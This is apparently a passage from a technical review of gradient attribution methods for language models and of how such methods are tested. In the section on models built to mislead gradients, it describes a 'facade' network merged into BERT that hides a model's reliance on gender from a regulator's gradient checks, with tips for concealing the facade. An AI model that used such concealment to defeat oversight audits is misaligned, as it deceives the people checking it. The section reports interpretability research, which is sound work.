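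Another problem with the straight path in a language model is that the points along it match no real words. Discretised integrated gradients uses a path whose intermediate points lie near the embeddings of real words, and sums the gradient times each step. Liu and colleagues describe another distortion near a baseline of zeros. It involves attention sinks, positions that attract a lot of attention almost regardless of their content. They think this distortion helps explain why integrated gradients did poorly in their tests. They also approximated the integral, as is done in practice, by evaluating the gradient at 20 points along the path, which could miss a short stretch where the output changes steeply.

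SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but over noisy copies of the input instead of points along a path. This evens out erratic changes in the gradient between nearby points. It helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to move some copies out of the flat region. At (1, 1) in the example, a copy has a nonzero gradient only if the noise lowers a + b by more than 1.

### The Jacobian Scopes and HETA

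Each of the three Scopes follows a different property of the final vector y. Semantic Scope uses w, the target token's row of the output table. When Liu and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.2, the prediction "truthful" depended most on the word "deceive" in the instructions, and "nice" on "argue".

Fisher Scope uses u₁, the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix, and suits predictions with several acceptable answers. When Llama-3.2 3B translated a difficult line of Dante, it spread its probability across several phrasings, so a score for a single next word would have explained only one of them.

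Temperature Scope measures how strongly each token affects the length of y, using ŷ, which is y divided by its length. A longer y multiplies all the logits by the same factor and makes the model more confident. For example, if two logits are 2 and 0, the first answer has a probability of 0.88. Doubling the length of y makes the logits 4 and 0 and raises that probability to 0.98.

HETA combines three quantities. Mₜ is the share of attention that flows from token t to the position of the prediction, weighted by the size of the vectors that attention carries. Sₜ, a measure of curvature, is the average size of the product of token t's own block of the Hessian and a random vector of +1s and −1s. Kₜ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token. Pramanik and colleagues set both weights, β and γ, to 0.5. The Hessian takes so much computation that for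 Llama-3.1-70B they included only the last six layers.

The curvature term is meant to detect effects that the gradient misses, but the second derivative can also be zero where the gradient is zero, as with min(a + b, 1) at (1, 1). Because Sₜ uses only the token's own block, it also misses interactions between tokens, such as the one in the earlier example F = xy. The masking term Kₜ can detect a single saturated token because it measures the effect of a real removal, but it fails for two redundant words, since masking either one alone leaves the output unchanged.

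### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed the words with the lowest scores instead of the highest. Their procedure, input reduction, works as follows:

1. Calculate gradient times input for every word.
2. Remove the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the shortened text and continue as long as its answer stays the same.

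If the scores and the model are sound, the words left at the end should be the ones that justify the answer. Feng and colleagues tested models on reading comprehension, SNLI's sentence pairs and questions about images. To find the shortest possible texts, they kept up to five alternatives at each step. The texts shrank to an average of 2.3 words for reading comprehension and image questions and 1.5 for SNLI, with little loss of confidence. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

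People did much worse with the reduced texts. Their reading comprehension score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76 to 41 per cent. When crowd workers compared the reduced texts with texts of the same length made by deleting words at random, they chose each about equally often in most of the tests.

Feng and colleagues report that the gradient selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search that measured each real deletion, so the linear estimate was good enough to find the least important word. The problem was in the model, which was insensitive to words that should have mattered. One question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage gave practice sites for both teams. "Broncos" had the lowest score, and removing it left the model's answer and confidence almost unchanged, although a person could no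 longer tell which team the question was about.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to the models' overconfidence on texts unlike the training data. To test this, they trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced texts. The average reduced question in reading comprehension then grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, while accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same.

The experiment also shows why scores for one text don't predict the effect of several deletions. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step of the reduction and the least important at the third. These scores came from actually deleting single words, so the reversal wasn't an error in the gradient. Removing another word had changed the effect of removing "advertisement".

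### Removing the highest-scoring tokens

Liu and colleagues ran a removal test on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used LAMBADA, in which the last word of a story can be guessed only from the wider context, and a set of German sentences with English translations. In 1,000 passages from each dataset, they replaced the embeddings of the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zeros and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. The table gives the combined score for LAMBADA, where a higher number means that removing the chosen tokens did more damage.

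| Model | Random | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Semantic Scope | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.35 | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
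| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.81 |

The gap between the gradient norm (Semantic Scope) and random choice is much larger than the gaps among most of the gradient methods. Setting an embedding to zero is a large change, so the derivative clearly contains useful information about large changes as well as infinitely small ones.

Liu and colleagues then compared the best of the three Scopes with the better of the two older methods for each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. A Scope won 10 of the comparisons, one was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won for Gemma-3 4B on translation. Having three candidates instead of two gave the Scopes a slight advantage, but that probably explains few of the wins, because most of the gaps were several times the standard error.

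A bigger qualification is that the comparison counted the plain gradient norm as a Scope, not as one of the older methods. On LAMBADA, the gradient norm alone accounted for at least half of the best Scope's lead over the older methods in the Llama and Gemma models. In Llama-3.2 3B, for example, it beat gradient times input by 0.04, and the other two Scopes added only 0.01. The distribution-level Scopes made a clearer difference in the Qwen models, where the gradient norm did slightly worse than the older methods and Temperature Scope did better.

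Fisher and Temperature Scope did well even though the test measures only the probability of the correct word, which neither method uses. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most. The test may also partly explain the result. Zeroing up to a fifth of a passage is such a large disturbance that a general measure of sensitivity may be enough to find tokens whose zeroing lowers the correct word's probability.

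Removal tests rank tokens within one passage, which is easier than predicting which passages will fail. With two possible answers, a saturated softmax shrinks the log-probability's gradient by the same factor for every token in a passage. The ranking stays the same, but a passage with a confident prediction can look much more stable than one with an uncertain prediction.

### Unnatural inputs and the amount of text kept

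The usual objection to removal tests is that they create inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing information or the strangeness of the input. Feng and colleagues found that a model can also keep its answer, and remain confident in it, when the input is reduced to a nonsensical fragment.

The choice of replacement can change the results considerably. Liu and colleagues repeated their test using the embedding of a padding token, which normally fills unused space, instead of zeros. For Gemma-3 1B on LAMBADA, Fisher Scope scored 1.67 and integrated gradients 0.69 with zeros. With padding, they scored 0.80 and 0.81, not far above the 0.63 for random choice. For Gemma-3 4B on translation, the Scopes' one clear loss with zeros became a win with padding. The Scopes kept their lead in the Llama and Qwen models.

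Other researchers responded to the objection with two tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which use the scores as probabilities. In Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of staying, and if it is removed, zeros replace its embedding. A good result means the output stays close to the original. Soft-NC reverses the probabilities, so high-scoring tokens are more likely to be removed, and a good result means the output changes a lot. Both tests divide their results by the change in output when the whole input is set to zero.

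Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious bias in these tests. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text in Soft-NS, so the output changes less even if the scores are meaningless. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS result of 0.132, while the plain gradient kept 21 and got 0.087. Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words and got 0.138.

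Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed target π. Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09, with an average of 0.35. For a target of 0.55, α is ½ and the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The order stays the same, but the expected number of tokens kept rises from 1.4 to 2.2. They repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and compare methods at the same target.

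With this control, random scores had the worst average Soft-NS result in both Llama and Mistral, but no method was consistently the best. The corrected Soft-NC results were less encouraging for gradients. In one model, the plain gradient averaged 0.490 and gradient times input 0.493, while integrated gradients and random scores both averaged 0.499. In the other, the plain gradient beat random scores, 0.878 to 0.779.

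Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need more context to do the task at all, or that the methods may rank the most important tokens in the wrong order. The second explanation would matter more for predicting failures, because changing a single word can be enough to cause one.

The control makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't make the inputs natural, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. The test still replaces whole embeddings with zeros. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid this by averaging over possible replacements. Their score for a token is

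log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown)].

To calculate the second probability, they try every token in the vocabulary in that position and weight each result by the probability the model assigns to that token given the rest of the prompt. For "police" in a sentence about a police officer, Llama-3.2-1B gave more weight to "customs" and "security" than to the original word. A negative score means the response would have been more likely, on average, with other words in that position.

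This resembles a change of wording more than deletion does, but it takes far more computation. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, the full calculation covers two million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues report that in most of their tests, their score beat or came close to gradient times input and four other methods. They used only seven prompts, too few to establish a general ranking.

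### HETA's results on removal tests

Pramanik and colleagues evaluated HETA with Soft-NS and Soft-NC, but without Huang and Chan's control. One dataset was LongRA, in which distracting sentences separate related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". With this dataset, HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The best of the nine other methods scored 2.05, and integrated gradients scored 1.87. In Llama-3.1-70B, HETA scored 9.9 and the next-best method scored 1.55.

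HETA's lead is large enough to deserve some suspicion. Without the control, part of it could come from HETA's scores being higher or lower on average than those of the other methods. The results also seem to be on a different scale from Huang and Chan's. Under their formula, Soft-NS must lie between 0 and 1, but the reported values range from −0.22 to 2.60.

HETA also has an advantage in any test that removes tokens, because its term Kₜ already measures what happens when the model loses a token. Pramanik and colleagues found that leaving out any of HETA's three components lowered the results, so Kₜ doesn't account for all of its success. Still, that success is only weak evidence that gradients or curvature can predict the effects of removing tokens. A fairer comparison would let the gradient methods use the same number of real removals.

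### Planted shortcuts

A planted-truth test avoids altered inputs at the time of scoring. The researcher does the following:

1. Choose a token that has no natural connection to the task.
2. Insert it into training examples so that it determines the label, whatever the rest of the text means.
3. Train the model, then check that adding or changing the token really does change its answers.
4. Calculate attribution scores on new texts and count how often the planted token comes out on top.

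Without the third step, a low score for the planted token could mean that the model never learned the shortcut. The token should also sometimes contradict the rest of the text. If it always appeared in positive reviews, the model could reach the same answer from the token or from the praise, and it would be unclear which of them should score highly.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of test to BERT and LSTM text classifiers. Some of the most popular versions of attribution methods did poorly even with the simplest shortcuts. The researchers recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model, because a method that works for one may fail for another.

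Planting a token gives a result that is easier to interpret than a removal score because we know the correct answer, but a planted shortcut is unusually simple. A method that finds one decisive token may still fail when a prediction depends on ten words that interact. We can plant more complicated rules, but then the correct scores are less obvious. If the label depends on the product of two tokens, for example, both are necessary and should probably rank equally. If either token is enough, a score based on single removals should be zero for both.

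Pramanik and colleagues built something close to a planted-truth test without training a model. Each of their 2,000 examples joins part of a story to a science passage that answers a question. In one example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, the next sentence states that photosynthesis takes place mainly in leaves, and the question is where photosynthesis happens. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the relevant words, and the test rewards scores on those words and penalises scores on the story.

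The weakness is that nobody checked whether the model depended on the passage. Most large language models have learned that photosynthesis happens in leaves, so the model might have given the same answer without the passage. The words a reader finds relevant could then differ from the words that affected the model's answer.

HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on this test, and integrated gradients scored between −0.41 and −0.28. These numbers are hard to interpret. The paper defines the score as the share on relevant words minus the share on the story, with all shares adding up to 1, so the score can't exceed 1. The negative scores don't show that integrated gradients did worse than chance, because giving every token the same score can also produce a negative result. In a 60-token example with 30 story tokens and 5 relevant ones, the result would be 5/60 − 30/60, or about −0.42.

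### Why studies rank the methods differently

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran two tests on each method. In the disruption test, they replaced the top-scoring tokens with zeros and measured how much of the correct answer's probability was left. In the recovery test, they kept only the top-scoring tokens. The total below is the recovery result minus the disruption result for Llama-3.1-8B, so higher is better.

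| Method | Completing facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Their own method, in the last row, works backwards through the network much as a gradient does, but with different rules for nonlinear steps. For some activations, it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. For min(a, 1) at a = 2, the slope is 0 but the ratio is ½. Multiplying this ratio by the input gives 1, the whole output, so saturation doesn't erase the token's contribution.

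The plain gradient scores close to random here, and integrated gradients does far better. Liu and colleagues found almost the reverse in Llama-3.2 3B, where the gradient norm scored 1.16 and integrated gradients scored 0.69. The models are closely related, so most of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests.

One difference is that Jantsch and colleagues removed tokens only from the passage or review, keeping the question and instructions intact, while Liu and colleagues ranked tokens across the whole prompt. Yin and Neubig found that gradients of a single word's output tend to be largest just before the predicted word. Removing those tokens can ruin the local grammar, so a method that picks them does well only if the test allows their removal. This can't be the full explanation, because when Jantsch and colleagues tested fact completion, they could remove any ordinary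 token, and the plain gradient was still only slightly better than random.

The studies also measured different outputs. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.09 is a loss of 0.81 in probability and 2.3 in log-probability. A fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 is a loss of about 0.01 in probability but 4.6 in log-probability. Compared with averaging probability, averaging log-probability, as Liu and colleagues did, therefore gives more weight to passages where the correct word was already unlikely and less to passages where the model was confident.

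Redundancy can also reverse a ranking. If the output is min(a + b, 1), keeping either word preserves all of it, and removing only one changes nothing. A method that ranks both words at the top does well on disruption. A method that ranks one of them first and an irrelevant word second does just as well on recovery, but shows no effect on disruption until it removes the other word. Jantsch and colleagues saw the two tests disagree on fact completion. Attention in the last layer was slightly better than their method on disruption (5.26 against 5.79, where lower is better) but much worse on recovery (24.83 against 33.88).

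The methods also often pick different words. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the 40 words that each of seven methods scored highest in each of 100 film reviews classified by BERT. The plain gradient and integrated gradients shared 40 per cent of their words. LIME, a perturbation method, shared 28 to 30 per cent with every other method. By comparison, two random sets of 40 words from a 140-word review would overlap by about 29 per cent.

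Lu and colleagues then showed crowd workers only the top words and asked them to guess whether the review was positive or negative. Integrated gradients scored 82, the plain gradient 80, gradient times input 52 and random words 43. The plain gradient came second here, though it was no better than random on film reviews in Jantsch and colleagues' test. But the workers could judge only whether the words made sense to them, so a method that highlights "superb" will do well even if the model based its answer on something else.

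## Models and inputs built to make gradients mislead

When two attribution methods pick different words, it is often unclear which one is wrong. Constructed counterexamples avoid this problem because their builders know the right answer. For example, someone can add a component that barely changes a model's predictions but makes its gradients point to the word "the". The gradients are then misleading about what the predictions depend on.

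A single model or input built to make gradients mislead refutes the claim that the word with the largest gradient always matters most. It doesn't show how often gradients mislead in ordinary models, because its builder deliberately looked for a failure. To learn that, we would need to know whether normal training produces components like the ones built to mislead, and whether ordinary texts resemble the edited ones.

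### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function h of the input to every logit. The new probability of answer a is

exp(z(a) + h) / Σ exp(z(k) + h) = exp(h) exp z(a) / (exp(h) Σ exp z(k)) = p(a).

The factor exp(h) cancels, so every probability stays the same for every input. But the gradient of the logit changes from ∇z(a) to ∇z(a) + ∇h. Since h can be any function, a suitable choice can turn this gradient into any vector.

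Suppose a measures the praise in a film review, b is an entry in the embedding of "the", and the logits are a for "positive" and 0 for "negative". Adding 100b to both logits gives a + 100b and 100b. The gradient of the positive logit with respect to (a, b) changes from (1, 0) to (1, 100), so "the" looks a hundred times as important as the praise. The margin between the logits is still a, so its gradient remains (1, 0).

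Adding h to every logit doesn't change the margin's gradient, because h cancels when we subtract one logit from the other. The gradient of the log-probability doesn't change either. It is ∇z(a) − Σ p(k)∇z(k), and the shift adds ∇h to the first term and Σ p(k)∇h to the second. These additions cancel because the probabilities sum to 1.

| Output differentiated | Gradient changes under a shared shift | Gradient shrinks when the model is confident |
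|---|---|---|
| One logit | Yes | No |
| Probability or log-probability of the top answer | No | Yes |
| Margin | No | No |

The margin is therefore the safest of these choices. Yin and Neubig's contrastive scores are also unaffected, since they are gradients of the difference between two outputs. The raw class scores that Simonyan and colleagues used are affected, and so is Semantic Scope. Integrated gradients doesn't help if we apply it to a single logit, because it averages the same altered gradients.

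*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect in VGG19, an image classifier. Heatmaps meant to locate a football were strongly distorted when computed from the altered logits but unchanged when computed from the probabilities. Removal tests have the same weakness if they measure the change in a logit, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

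Logit gradients in ordinary models often look sensible, even though the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not constrain a shift shared by all the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a logit also roughly estimates how typical the input is of its class, so its gradient points towards more typical inputs. When they trained an image classifier to improve this estimate, its gradients identified unimportant pixels more accurately, and training it to worsen the estimate had the opposite effect. Penalising large gradients also helped, so smoothness may be part of the explanation. If Srinivas and Fleuret are right, a logit gradient can look convincing for reasons that have little to do with how the model chooses between answers.

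### Why a gradient can change while the output doesn't

A shared shift does not change the margin's gradient, but another construction by Srinivas and Fleuret can change the gradient of any output. They add a wave with a tiny height and a very high frequency, ε sin(mx), to the output. The wave changes the output by at most ε but can change its slope by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 100,000, these limits are 0.001 and 100. The wave's second derivative reaches m²ε, which is 10 million here, so a linear estimate near this input becomes inaccurate after a very small step.

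Curvature can also let a change in one token alter the gradient at another. Over a step d, the gradient changes by

∫₀¹ H(x + td)d dt,

where H is the Hessian. The change in output along the same line depends only on the part of the gradient that points along d. Any part of Hd perpendicular to d can therefore change the gradient without affecting the output.

For example, the function F = xy stays at 0 as the input moves from (0, 1) to (0, −1), but its gradient goes from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). Changing y has reversed the effect of a later change in x. Similarly, replacing one word can change how a model would respond to edits elsewhere in the sentence, even though its answer stays the same. A gradient computed before the first edit may then be a poor guide to the effect of the second.

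### A second network that dominates the gradients

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, hid a text model's gradients behind those of a second network, which they call a facade. They built the combined model as follows:

1. Train a BERT model for a task in the normal way.
2. Train the facade, a smaller transformer, to give all answers nearly equal scores while placing as much of the attribution as possible on chosen tokens. These were either the first word of the text or stop words, such as "the" and "of".
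3. Add the facade's outputs to BERT's. The facade barely favours any answer, so BERT still determines the prediction.
4. Merge the two networks layer by layer. Each pair of weight matrices becomes two blocks of one larger matrix with zeros elsewhere, so the networks run side by side without affecting each other.

The merged model is the same size as BERT-large, a standard model, and runs on the same code. Wang and colleagues suggest shuffling the rows and columns and adding slight noise to the zeros to make the facade harder to detect.

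The tests covered sentiment classification, sentence pairs from SNLI, question answering, and deciding whether a biography describes a surgeon or a physician. The merged models gave the same answer as the originals for 99 per cent of the sentiment examples and 98 per cent of the sentence pairs. Accuracy fell most in question answering with the stop-word facade, where the share of exactly correct answers dropped from 77.0 to 73.4 per cent.

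The table gives the percentage of texts in which the first word had the highest score, before and after merging with the first-word facade.

| Task | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Surgeon or physician | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |

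These scores come from the gradient of the loss, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit. Differentiating the margin wouldn't have helped in the sentiment task either, because with two answers the loss gradient is the margin gradient times a number that is the same for every token. Wang and colleagues divide each score by the total, which removes that number.

The facade also misled searches for damaging edits. HotFlip changed the original sentiment model's answer with a single swap in 31.7 per cent of texts. With the first-word facade, it needed two swaps to reach a similar share, because the first swap usually replaced the opening word. The stop-word facade delayed it much more, because HotFlip tried the stop words before the words that mattered. Counting these swaps to measure robustness would therefore overestimate it. Training can accidentally cause the same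 problem, which researchers call gradient masking. Input reduction was also misleading, with the share of stop words among the remaining words rising from 22 to 62 per cent in the sentiment task.

The facade mostly failed to distort integrated gradients. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that integrated gradients gives equal scores to two models with equal outputs on all inputs. That can't explain why it did better than plain gradients, which also have this property if the outputs are equal throughout embedding space. A better explanation is that integrated gradients averages gradients over a long path from a baseline to the text. By completeness, the facade's contributions to the scores add up to the change in its output between those two points, which is small if the facade is nearly neutral at both. A steep slope close to the text then has little effect on the average.

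The resistance has limits. When Wang and colleagues first trained the original sentiment model to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8 per cent of texts. For sentence pairs, the figure was only 5.6 per cent.

The training data for the biography task was deliberately unbalanced so that the model would rely on gender. Gradient times input at first gave gender pronouns 15 per cent more attribution than the average token. After the model was merged with a facade from the sentiment task, the pronouns received 56 per cent less than average, although accuracy barely changed. A developer could use such a merge to hide bias from a regulator who checked only the gradients. Integrated gradients still gave the pronouns above-average scores.

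A regulator who deleted the pronouns and ran the model would probably also notice the bias, because the facade has so little influence on the predictions. Wang and colleagues also expect methods that use no gradients, such as LIME, to be unaffected, and recommend using several different methods. They used two networks because, in preliminary tests, training a single text model to have misleading gradients noticeably reduced its accuracy. The experiment shows that a developer can make gradients mislead on purpose, but it gives little reason to think that ordinary training produces facades.

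### Synonyms that change the scores but not the answer

Changing a few words of the text can also change attribution scores, even when the model stays the same. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, searched for such edits in five datasets and six kinds of classifier, including BERT and RoBERTa. Their attack first blanks out each word in turn to find those that most affect the scores. It then takes these words one at a time, tries up to 15 synonyms for each, and keeps the one that changes the scores most without changing the predicted class.

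In one short film review, the attack replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The classifier remained 99 per cent confident that the review was positive, but the correlation between the old and new integrated gradients scores was below 0.2. Across all the datasets and classifiers, the attack changed the scores of plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention more than replacing words with random synonyms did.

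This is a worst-case search, but two results suggest that the problem isn't limited to rare combinations of words. Edits chosen for one classifier also changed the scores of others, though less. Ivankay and colleagues then compiled fixed lists of common replacements, such as "decent" for "good", and applied them to new texts without using the model to choose the edits, which also lowered the correlation.

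But some of the replacements were not synonyms. In a news story, the attack changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton", and the lists replaced "movie" with "cinematographic". When an edit changes the meaning or makes the sentence odd, it may be appropriate for the model to rely on different words, and the scores should change.

This objection applies more strongly to *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022). They edited 872 film-review sentences classified by RoBERTa, and counted an edit as successful if the model's answer stayed the same but the integrated gradients scores changed substantially. Misspellings succeeded for 86.0 per cent of sentences, synonyms for 67.1, different forms of the same word for 39.5 and deletions for 32.1. Each type of edit except deletion changed two words or fewer on average.

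The 86 per cent is hard to interpret because the attack misspelled the highest-scoring word, for example changing "astounding" to "astoumding". If the model no longer recognises that word but still gives the right answer, it must be using other words, and a faithful method should move the attribution to them. Atmakuri and colleagues mention this redistribution as a possible cause. In the deletion test, they removed the lowest-scoring words, which probably explains much of the gap between 86 and 32 per cent. The synonym result is better evidence of instability, because a good synonym preserves what the word contributes.

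Neither study compared the scores with the effects of removing words from the edited text, so we can't tell whether the new scores were wrong or the model had come to depend on different words. Either way, scores from the original text would have been a poor guide to the edited one. A change in the scores also doesn't reliably indicate failure, since both searches found texts where the scores changed greatly but the answer stayed the same.

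### Scores from models with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers and recalculated the saliency scores. If the scores hardly change, they can't depend much on what the model has learned. In another version of the test, they compared the scores from a normal model with those from a model trained on randomly shuffled labels.

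Plain gradients passed both tests on image classifiers. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture after the weights were randomized. The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the scores kept their signs. Signed scores lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the object remained visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values.

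Studies on text have reached different conclusions. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, gradually randomised a BERT sentiment classifier from the output layer downwards and checked the integrated gradients scores on only about ten examples. The scores soon became unrelated to the originals, with a median cosine similarity close to zero. They attribute the difference from images to summing positive and negative values across a token's embedding, which removes the input's pattern.

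Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) used four datasets and four pretrained models in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They compared two classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their final layers, and then a trained classifier with one whose final layers were still random. The table gives the average overlap between the top quarter of tokens for each classifier in a pair, as a percentage of the tokens that appear in at least one of the two lists. Two random selections from a long text would overlap by about 14 per cent. SHAP, which uses no gradients here, estimates the average effect of adding each token to different subsets of the other tokens.

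| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

A trained classifier's gradient norms resembled those of an untrained classifier as much as those of its trained twin. But the untrained classifier kept its pretrained encoder, the large part of the network that processes the text, so the test didn't remove everything the model had learned. Zafar and colleagues also used norms, which discard the gradient's sign. A random final layer can reverse a word's effect while leaving its gradient large, which probably explains much of the disagreement with Kokhlikyan and colleagues. The result still matters for forecasting failures because it suggests that the gradient norm mostly measures how sensitive the encoder is to a token, and much less what the classifier does with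 it.

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) later repeated the test and found a clearer gap. For the ordinary models, the overlap was 33 to 44 per cent between trained twins and 16 to 27 per cent between trained and untrained models. In *More Than Words* (2021), Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues scored whole sentences instead of tokens. For integrated gradients, this usually made trained twins agree more but did not better separate trained models from untrained ones.

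If a review contains several words of praise, twin models can reach the same answer from different words, so disagreement between them isn't necessarily an error either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

Even in untrained models, the scores predicted the effects of removing words better than chance, which Zafar and colleagues count as another failure. That criticism seems mistaken, because an untrained network is still a function of its input, and a faithful score should describe that function. The result does show that success on a removal test isn't evidence that the model has learned anything sensible.

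The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. A method can pass because its scores change with the weights, even if those scores don't predict how editing the input changes the output.

### The impossibility theorem

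Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what an attribution score reveals about a model's behaviour when one feature changes by up to a distance δ. For example, a user may want to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output of several baselines.
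- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

At least part of the baseline must also lie more than δ from the feature's current value, and the set of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way within δ of that value and follow straight lines further out. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second condition.

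Now take any two behaviours within δ, such as rising and falling, and any rule for telling them apart from the scores. Let the sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of detecting the second behaviour in any model that has it, and the specificity its lowest chance of correctly recognising the first. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves the same, so the scores provide no guarantee better than guessing.

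The proof constructs two models with opposite behaviour and the same score. In an example with one feature, the feature's value is 1, the baseline is 0 and δ = 0.5. As the feature goes from 0.5 to 1.5, the first model's output rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the second's falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Both output 1 when the feature is 1. Outside this range, we can use straight lines to bring both outputs to 1 at the baseline. By completeness, each score is then 1 − 1 = 0, so no rule based on the score can distinguish the models. We can get any other score by changing both models' output at the baseline. With more features, linearity lets us treat this one separately, and the same argument applies.

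Integrated gradients is complete if the function is smooth enough along the path. It is also linear, because when a function is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, its derivative with respect to a feature depends only on that feature's function. The theorem therefore covers integrated gradients. It also covers SHAP, but not the plain gradient, which isn't complete. In the example, the plain gradient is 1 for one model and −1 for the other, so it correctly distinguishes them.

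*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms, including completeness, tend to produce similar scores, so switching from one to another may not help much.

### Replies and narrower questions

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may favour simpler functions than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution methods to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. The experiments did not include text.

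Another reply is that integrated gradients measures the effect of replacing a feature with its baseline, rather than the effect of changing it slightly. Each model in the proof gives the same output at the feature's current value and at its baseline, so a score of 0 is correct for that replacement. This may be why integrated gradients can do well on removal tests and still fail to predict the effect of a small change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that every such method depends on choices like the baseline, and that researchers should report those choices with the scores.

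Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient can perfectly distinguish a nearly flat output from a changing one if the distance is small enough. They state this for a whole class of models, but their proof chooses the distance separately for each model, so the result guarantees no more than the definition of a derivative does. No single distance works for a rich class, because a function can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beyond it.

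For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. If its Lipschitz constant is known, random samples can detect sensitivity with any desired reliability. In their example, with ten features and a Lipschitz constant of 1, a detection rate above 90 per cent takes about 20,000 runs.

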